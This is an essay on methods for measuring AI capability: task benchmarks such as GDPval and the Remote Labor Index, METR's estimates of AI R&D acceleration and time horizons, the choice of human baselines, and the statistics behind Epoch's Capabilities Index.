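OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US economic output. Within those sectors, the researchers favored occupations with the largest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes the necessary files and requires a finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's product with a professional's without knowing which is which. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

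The best model in the original GDPval paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under 48% of the time. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4, and Burnham considers the test close to saturated. OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), so the series does not cover the current frontier models.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a set of 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Many involve design, video, audio or 3D models. Graders look at the client's brief, the freelancer's work and the AI's work, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

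Burnham said in early 2026 that AI was nowhere near saturating the Remote Labor Index, and that its failures were obvious. In one test case, a model had to draw the Superman logo in a graphics program and submitted an unrecognizable blob. Much stronger models have come out since then, so these failures may not reflect what AI can do today.

In late 2025, results from GDPval suggested that AI was close to matching professionals, while results from the Remote Labor Index suggested that it could do almost none of their work. Both tests used real work and human graders, but they differed mainly in which work they sampled. Many GDPval tasks call for written documents, which language models are good at producing, while many Remote Labor Index projects require specialized software and visual judgment.

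Neither is a random sample of the work people do. GDPval weights occupations by their economic importance, but within each occupation the experts picked tasks that they could write down and hand over with the relevant files. This leaves out much of a typical job, such as finding out what a client wants or noticing that nobody has ordered the parts, so a win rate of 83% doesn't mean that AI can do 83% of the work in those occupations.

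Epoch's researchers disagree about how much of a failure this is. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks there, points out that OpenAI presented GDPval as a possible leading indicator of automation, but productivity statistics haven't risen to match the scores. Burnham thinks people read too much into the name. He takes a high score to mean that workers can hand self-contained assignments to AI, which fits his own experience. His colleague Florian Brand compares the tasks to fixing bugs, where AI has changed how programmers spend their day without replacing them.

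### Measuring effects on AI research

Another option is to measure how AI affects people's work, most simply by asking them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed people about AI tools at work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

People are poor judges of how much AI tools speed up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of the time, yet believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2026) objected that a staff survey cited in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was too small, and its answer options too coarse, to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

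METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November and was a more ambitious attempt. Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

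Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One explanation for that lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent improvement look faster than it was.

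The choice of models also matters, because including the unreleased ones rules out one account of recent progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, someone could argue that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise no change of pace.

The choice of benchmarks is a problem for this measurement too. The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and some of those benchmarks are close to saturated. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's own warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Messier work may not have sped up as much.

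The acceleration could have causes other than AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as an explanation. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

If that is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress.

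Finding better methods in turn takes both labor and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery depends on their product:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labor, which is the top of Cotra's range of about four to nine. Cotra then raises the estimate to roughly ten, because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is close, but self-reports are weak support for the reasons above. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on how much labor matters compared with experiments.

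Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR writes that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions covered measures of intermediate progress, estimates of how quickly methods were improving, and details about bottlenecks. METR could still disclose that its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

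METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and had good reason to protect its reputation for independence. It also acknowledges that companies could deny it access in the future if it criticizes redactions. The published data support some acceleration, plausibly by a factor of 1.4 or 1.9. Believing that the pace fully doubled, and that AI was the main cause, depends largely on trusting METR's judgment.

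### What harder tests cost

As AI gets better, tests that it can't already pass become more expensive. Suppose researchers want 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and want two people to attempt each one as a human baseline. That takes 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours, or 80 weeks of full-time work. At $300 an hour for specialists, the attempts would cost $960,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks. METR uses timed human attempts like these for its software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, says in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

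Money isn't the only constraint. A benchmark that takes six months to build can be out of date by the time it is ready.

Epoch's researchers are less worried about this. They point out that GPT-4 saturated many language tests and the first reasoning models then saturated many mathematics tests, but researchers came up with harder ones each time. Careful design can also make a benchmark last longer. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in late 2023, lasted about two years despite the arrival of reasoning models. Experts had tested its questions on one another to make sure that, for example, a physicist couldn't easily answer the chemistry ones.

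Burnham argues that the cost should be compared with the AI industry's revenue, which is growing too. He recommends releasing a few sample tasks early and abandoning the project if models solve them. Even a benchmark that is saturated on the day of its release is useful, because it turns a vague impression of what AI can do into a documented result. Adamczewski adds that AI speeds up building benchmarks. He guesses that it doubles his own speed, though he admits that people are bad at estimating this.

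Some tests can also become harder without a complete redesign. In MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR, an AI system must recreate an existing program from its documentation and a working copy it can experiment with, without seeing the source code. The programs can range from a few lines of code to millions. Before the release, AI had recreated a program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. It had not yet fully recreated the largest program, which has around 100,000 lines. Epoch's collection of unsolved mathematics problems avoids leaked answers in another way, because the answers don't exist at first.

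These arguments are convincing for anyone who wants to know what AI can do or which model is better, but weaker for anyone who needs to know what AI can't do. A company that wants to show that its model is too weak to be dangerous needs tests that the model fails, so a saturated benchmark doesn't help. For this purpose, even a few months without a good test could matter a great deal.

### Writing the selection rule first

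Researchers who choose tasks after seeing the scores can make AI look better or worse without changing a single answer. They can guard against this by publishing a selection rule before they test anything. The rule should state:

- what kind of ability or work the tasks represent, and where they come from;
- how the researchers will pick tasks from that source, and which ones they will leave out, such as work that requires talking to a client;
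- whether they will drop tasks that AI can already do, which models they will use to decide, and how those models score on the full set before anything is dropped;
- who checks the answers, and how the researchers will correct everyone's scores if they find a mistake later;
- which tasks will stay private, and which companies may already have seen them;
- which tools and scaffold each system gets, how much it can spend, and how many attempts it has;
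- who grades the results, what the graders can see, and what counts as success;
- when the researchers will retire or replace the test.

When researchers replace a benchmark, they should run several models on both versions under the same conditions. They can then use the scores to compare the two versions and continue the old series, even though the questions differ.

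## Which people AI systems are compared with

Once researchers have chosen the tasks, they need human results to compare with the AI's. A claim of "human level" performance means little until we know who the people were, what they already knew and what conditions they worked under.

METR ran into this problem when it tested AI agents on a small set of real issues from its own software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the code's maintainers. The gap probably has more to do with the maintainers' familiarity with the code than with talent. The agents succeeded about as often as METR would expect from the contractors' times, but less often than it would expect from the maintainers' times. They could therefore look human-level or well below it, depending on which group METR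 compared them with.

### Three reference groups

DeepMind's framework uses the broadest group, adults with at least the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to be demographically representative. They set the age and education minimums because real-world tasks often require knowledge and skills that people develop in adulthood and through formal education.

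DeepMind's sample includes only adults who finished secondary school, which can lower an AI's percentile. Suppose 40% of a country's adults didn't finish secondary school, and an AI outperforms all of them and half of the others. It would be at the 50th percentile of DeepMind's sample but the 70th percentile of all adults.

A percentile also describes only one ability at a time. If the ten abilities in the framework were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The real share is higher because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, but a system that beats the median on all ten is still more broadly capable than most people in the sample. Small samples also make the highest percentiles unreliable, since the 99th percentile of 100 people depends on a single person. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample will capture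 the full range of human ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "well-educated adult" rather than sampling real people. They mean abilities that well-educated people often have, so a system doesn't need the combined expertise of every chemist, lawyer and historian. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates this standard highly for precision. That seems generous, because the phrase leaves open how much education counts and how recent it has to be. Someone who got the top mark in Advanced Placement chemistry at 18 might not get it at 45, but would still be well educated. Two research teams could therefore recruit very different groups of well-educated adults.

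METR compares AI with people who do similar work for a living. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its contractors are skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. But they are new to the project, so METR likens them to freelancers or new hires and says their times probably overstate how long an expert would need in a familiar job. METR uses these times to calculate an AI's time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts the AI will succeed half the time.

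Working conditions can differ even between tests that compare AI with skilled people. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that the people who attempted METR's longest machine-learning tasks could use AI assistants, while the human baseline for the WeirdML benchmark is a typical AI researcher assumed to work without them. AI help makes people faster, so the tasks count as shorter and the tested AI's time horizon looks shorter too. If assistants keep improving, new baselines won't be comparable with old ones unless researchers keep the permitted assistants the same.

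DeepMind's sample is better for finding out whether an AI has the general abilities of an ordinary educated person. METR's contractors are more useful to a manager deciding whether to give a self-contained programming job to an AI or a freelancer. The manager could not learn from either comparison whether the AI could replace someone who has worked on the project for years.

### Weaknesses in published human baselines

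Many published comparisons are less careful than these, and most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had no human baseline. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found widespread problems in existing baselines. Researchers used small samples or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different sets of questions, and didn't report how uncertain the results were.

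These problems can easily change the result of a comparison between AI and people. Suppose 7 out of 10 people pass a test. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate in their population runs from about 35% to 93%, so most people might fail the test or nearly everyone might pass it. Recruiting more people would narrow the interval, but the result would still be a poor guide to the general population if they were all graduate students from the researchers' own department. And if people answer only some of the questions given to the AI, the AI may face a harder test.

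Better reporting would at least reveal these weaknesses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the people's test and the AI's. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible, and provide another reference point, such as expert judgment.

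### Calibrating scores to the world's population

Romero and colleagues propose a common reference group for every test: everyone alive. They build on ADeLe's scales for rating questions. In the new version, a question's level depends on *p*, the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

level = −log_B(*p*)

The base *B* is the factor by which the share of people who succeed falls with each level. With a base of 10, one person in 10 can answer a level 1 question, one in 100 a level 2 question, and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. At the top of the range, these levels are more informative than percentiles, because one person in 1,000 and one in 100,000 both round to the 100th percentile.

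Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start with published results for particular groups, such as the schoolchildren who take the international PISA and TIMSS assessments. The researchers give a language model a question, the group's success rate and a description of the group. The model then estimates the success rate of the world's population, allowing for age, access to schooling, forgetting, language and other differences.

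The researchers checked this method on cases where they already knew the overall success rate. They gave the language model the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people, and had it estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Using the subgroup's own rate as the estimate would have given an error of about 7 points.

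The results for TIMSS, which covers many countries, were much worse. The average error was 12 to 16 points, and the correlation between the estimates and the true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83 with the true rates, so by this measure the adjustment made the estimates worse. This casts doubt on estimates for the whole world, where differences in schooling and language are even larger and there is no true rate to check against. Romero and colleagues also warn that language models have Western biases and that the errors grew with cultural distance.

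They then estimated a separate base for each ability, because ADeLe had assumed a base of 10 for all of them:

| Ability | Estimated base | Implied share of people who succeed at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Handling a large volume of material | 32 | 1 in 34 million |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Comprehension; spatial reasoning | about 1 | nearly everyone |

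The exact shares aren't reliable because the tests contain few very hard questions. A base of about 1 suggests that ADeLe's ratings for comprehension barely track what people find difficult. For understanding other minds, questions with higher ratings appeared easier, probably because there were too few examples. Still, the differences are large enough to show that level 5 in one ability isn't equivalent to level 5 in another. So although the trend lines have passed level 5 in every group of abilities, AI may not be equally far ahead of people in all of them.

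Even with perfect calibration, researchers would still have to choose which population to compare an AI with. If an AI outperforms 99.9% of humanity at organic chemistry, they still know little about how it compares with chemists. But the method takes a description of the target group as input, so researchers could ask for an estimate for chemists instead.

### Errors in METR's human times

METR measures how long people take on its tasks where it can, but it has few measurements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each of the 228 tasks in METR's suite. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate. METR (2026) estimated in March that 80% of single attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates were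 within a factor of four.

METR also leaves out failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. This matters because only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in 2 and 3 hours, and the other two give up after 6. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, √(2 × 3), and records about 2.4 hours, even though half the people hadn't finished after 6.

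One of the study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), defends this choice by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If someone gave up because of a computer problem, the attempt is little evidence of how long the task takes. But some failures surely did reflect difficulty, so the recorded times are probably too short.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis from November 2026, found that taking failed attempts into account raises AI time horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. AI wrote nearly all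 the code for the reanalysis, but the code is public, so others can check it.

The doubling time is more stable because it depends on the ratio between horizons. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and it cancels out of the ratio. An error that grows with task length does not cancel, as this made-up example shows:

| Human times | Earlier model's horizon | Horizon a year later | Growth | Doubling time |
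|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 times | 6 months |
| All tasks really take 2.3 times as long | 2.3 hours | 9.2 hours | 4 times | 6 months |
| Only the 4-hour tasks really take twice as long | 1 hour | 8 hours | 8 times | 4 months |

The last row illustrates a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for. METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. Those people would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so METR would have underestimated how long the hard tasks take typical professionals, and AI would be improving faster than the published trend suggests. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

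Such a bias would have less effect on the long-run trend. METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, which is about 13 doublings. If the recorded times were accurate for the shortest tasks and gradually fell to half the true value for the longest, the true range would be about 14 doublings, and the long-run doubling time would be only about 7% shorter. Recent progress is harder to measure because it depends on the longest tasks, most of which have no measured human times. METR acknowledges that systematic errors in the estimated lengths of these tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

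Random errors could have the opposite effect, making recent progress look faster than it was. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones that METR overestimated, just as the top scorers on an exam are more likely to have been lucky. METR suggested that correcting for this might lower the horizons of the leading models of early 2026 by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The correction made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it would make recent progress look slower.

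The estimated rate of progress changes much more when AI systems are compared with how reliably people complete tasks of the same length. People, like AI systems, fail more often as tasks get longer, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than people. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's usual measure over the same period.

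The 1.9-month figure is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. If the success rates of people and AI fall at similar speeds as tasks get longer, a small improvement in the AI can greatly increase the task length at which the two rates are equal. Once the AI is more reliable at every length, there is no such length. The measure also depends on counting people's failures, and METR doubts that many of those failures reflect the difficulty of the task.

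### Whether a human yardstick makes AI look uneven

Comparisons with people tend to show that AI is "jagged", meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others. One objection is that this result depends on the choice of scale. On a percentile scale, the median human score for every ability is 50 by definition, so a system looks uneven whenever its pattern of strengths differs from ours. On a scale built around a typical language model, the model would have a flat profile and people would look jagged, scoring very well at remembering last week and very badly at summarizing a long book in a minute.

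Human time has a similar problem as a measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard METR's tasks are for AI, and compared this with how long the tasks take people. Difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

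Even so, the time people take on a task predicts AI performance well overall. Kwa and colleagues found that it explained roughly 80% of the variation in AI systems' average success rates. Romero and colleagues also cite evidence that people and AI tend to make mistakes on the same questions, if researchers find a good measure of difficulty. They compare a human-based scale to measuring length in average human feet, which works even for objects that look nothing like feet. A scale based on AI systems would keep shifting as new models came out.

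The unevenness is also useful to know about. Most jobs assume a human mix of abilities, so it makes sense to keep comparing AI with people when judging whether it could do those jobs. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing time horizons alongside a plot of how human time relates to difficulty for AI, which would show readers where a small improvement in ability produced a large gain in the horizon.

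## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most AI models are tested only on the benchmarks that were current when they came out. Developers stop reporting scores on a benchmark once it saturates, and new benchmarks are usually run only on recent models. To compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, researchers therefore have to work out how hard the different benchmarks are. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for about 40 benchmarks and puts all the models on a single scale.

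### Linking exams through shared students

Suppose Ana scores 60% on one school's exam and Ben scores 60% on another's. We can't tell who is better, because one exam may be harder. But if other students took both exams and averaged 75% on Ana's and 50% on Ben's, Ben's exam was harder and he is probably the better student.

Epoch AI borrowed this idea from item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. In the ECI, the models are the students and the benchmarks are the exams.

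Models can also be linked through several tests. In an early ECI dataset, the small model Llama 2-7B scored 17% on GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a math competition. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but GPT-4 links them because it shares GSM8K with Llama 2-7B and OTIS Mock AIME with GPT-5.

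That connection is weak, however. Only five models in this dataset have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and all of them scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME's competition problems. We can tell from these scores that the competition problems are much harder, but not how much harder. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty help to fill such gaps, and Epoch added a set of older benchmarks to cover a wider range.

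### The logistic test model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind the index:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale, and *a* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%.

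The slope determines how steep the middle is. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML and ARC-AGI:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

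For WeirdML at ECI 140, C − D is −5.4. Multiplying by 0.08 gives −0.432, so the score is 1 / (1 + e^0.432) = 0.39. For ARC-AGI at ECI 150, the same steps give 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966 and a score of 0.72. ARC-AGI is better at separating models with an ECI near 145, while WeirdML can still separate models that are further apart.

We can also run the formula backward to get a capability from a score *p*:

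C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

Two imaginary benchmarks, A and B, show how this links tests. Each has a slope of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 130 scores 73% on A and 27% on B. Since ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1 and the slope is 0.1, the model is 10 points above A's difficulty and 10 points below B's, so A's difficulty is 120 and B's is 140. Another model, tested only on B, scored 50%, which gives it an ECI of 140. We can predict that it would score about 88% on A.

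The backward formula also shows why saturated benchmarks are uninformative. On ARC-AGI, an increase from 50% to 51% corresponds to a gain of 0.2 ECI points, while an increase from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.4. Near the top, one lucky answer or one mistake in the answer key can change the ECI estimate more than a real improvement in the model.

The formula assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, which isn't always true. Random guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in the answer key lower the practical maximum. Without a correction for these errors, some questions still seem too hard for a model that has reached that maximum.

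### Fitting the index

Epoch starts with only the scores, so it has to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope at once. It uses a Bayesian method that generates thousands of combinations of these numbers, and combinations that explain the scores well appear more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across the combinations, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

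The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It allows scores to deviate most from the curve near its middle and less near its ends. If a benchmark's typical error is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, it is 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

Epoch calculates these values without using a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. If later models get higher values, the increase comes from their scores rather than from an assumption that AI improves over time.

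Epoch's index includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, where 1 is full marks. A model whose only scores are 99% on ten easy benchmarks doesn't qualify, because almost any highly capable model would get those scores. Once a model qualifies, the index uses all its scores, including those near 0 or 1. Epoch therefore can't place a new frontier model until it has been tested on enough benchmarks that are neither trivial nor impossible for it, so the index depends on a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

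The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers may publish only their best results, so Epoch AI relies on the other two sources to reduce this bias. It has no similar way to correct for companies that train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. If so, ECIs understate how far those models are behind the leading proprietary ones.

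### What the anchors do

The scores alone can't determine the numbers on the scale. If we add 7 to every capability and every difficulty, C − D stays the same, and so does every predicted score. If we double all the capabilities and difficulties and halve the slopes, the predictions don't change either. Someone has to choose a starting point and a unit, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

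Epoch's fixed points are two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It converts each raw capability as follows:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Epoch applies this conversion separately to every combination of numbers that the computer generates, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scores 130 and GPT-5 always scores 150. These anchor scores have no uncertainty, but that doesn't mean the two models' capabilities are known more precisely than those of other models. Any uncertainty about the distance between the anchors is included in the intervals of all the other models.

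Suppose one combination puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.8, GPT-5 at 2.6 and a newer model at 3.0. The newer model's ECI is then 130 + 20 × 1.2 / 0.8 = 160. If another combination differs only in putting GPT-5 at 2.7, the newer model's ECI is 130 + 20 × 1.2 / 0.9, or about 157, even though its raw capability is still 3.0.

The effect grows with distance from the anchors, and models that took few informative tests have wide intervals anyway. These values come from the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026:

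| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 109.7 | 101.7–114.1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | none |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, but this alone doesn't show that the two models are indistinguishable. An error in the distance between the anchors shifts both values in the same direction and barely changes the gap between them. To judge whether the models differ, we would need the uncertainty of the gap itself.

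Ratios of ECI values are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch intends equal steps on the scale to represent equal gains, but they may not.

### Progress and efficiency in the Rosetta Stone paper

Google DeepMind paid for the Rosetta Stone paper, and some DeepMind researchers are coauthors, but the ECI belongs to Epoch alone. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing.

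They used a simpler fitting method than today's ECI and set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The conversion above gives GPT-4 an ECI of 125, close to its September 2026 score of 126 despite the different data and method.

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of frontier models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or about 13 ECI points.

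They then asked how much of the progress came from better methods and how much from training on more computing power. They assumed that capability depends on training compute F like this:

C = k ln F + b

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation has four models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, so differences in capability within a generation should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168.

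With that value, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute (e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6).

This estimate is very rough, ranging from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The Llama 2 models suggest a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20. Compute made less difference among the Llama 3.1 models, so the calculation attributes more of the improvement to better methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why that generation is different. Twelve models from one company are also limited evidence about the whole industry. The formula leaves out the compute a model uses while answering, so if a reasoning model scores higher because it thinks for longer, that gain counts as a better method.

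### A test for acceleration

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could detect a sudden speed-up in AI progress. They simulated models and benchmarks, doubled the models' rate of improvement at a chosen date, and calculated the resulting scores. They then fitted a trend with one bend to the frontier models. They counted the speed-up as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a large enough factor.

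With realistic noise, the test detected a doubling within two to three months when every model sped up. But it also found an acceleration in 38% of the artificial histories that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

A detection is therefore weak evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rate of progress has doubled, and the test always detects a real doubling. Out of 100 cases, it would detect all 20 real accelerations and give about 30 false positives, so a detection would raise the probability only from 20% to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test as a prompt to look for other evidence.

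In the real data, the best-fitting bend was in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling the researchers were looking for. Epoch later found signs of a speed-up in other measures, including METR's time horizon, and that agreement is more convincing than the bend alone.

### Current values and the frontier trend

Epoch's September 2026 analysis fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, using only those that set a record when they came out. The line for reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the other models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. In late February 2025 the reasoning line was about 8 points above the other one, so reasoning models brought a jump as well as a faster rate.

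The size of the speed-up depends on how the analyst divides the models. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI split the whole frontier at April 2024 and found gains of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after. That is slightly less than a doubling, while an increase from 6 to 14 is slightly more than a doubling. Both analyses give a similar current rate.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Extending the September trend line to the week of Claude Fable 5.2's release gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record-setter. The new score is at the top of that range, which suggests that progress has sped up again but doesn't establish it. The November score also comes from a later version of the index than the September line.

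### What happens to old scores

Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new data can change the ECI of a model that nobody has retested. If strong new models do worse than expected on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty rises, and so do the estimated capabilities of the older models tested on it. New results for GPT-5 can shift the ECI of every other model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because they change the distance between the anchors.

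The newest benchmarks are especially likely to cause revisions. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of these tests, because nearly every model scores close to zero at first. A better estimate requires models that can answer a good share of the questions.

Epoch AI tells users to expect slight shifts, but some have been large enough to matter:

| Model | Earlier ECI | Later ECI |
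|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 140.6 | 144.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 |

Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the current rate. New benchmarks probably don't account for all three points, because Epoch has also changed its statistical method, and some of these models may have new scores.

Mixing versions of the index can therefore mislead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra's earlier value of 166. Comparing that with Claude Fable 5.2's 174 puts the gap at 8 points, or about seven months of progress. With GPT-6 Astra's later value, the gap is 5 points, or about four months. Anyone quoting an ECI should say when they looked it up, and anyone drawing a trend should take every value from the same version. Epoch has also said that it may revisit the anchors, which would change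 every model's score.

How questions are grouped into benchmarks affects the result, even when the questions stay the same. Ho and colleagues give the example of splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty. The halves would count as separate tests in the fit, so their questions would get roughly twice the weight, although the split adds no information about the models.

### One dimension or several

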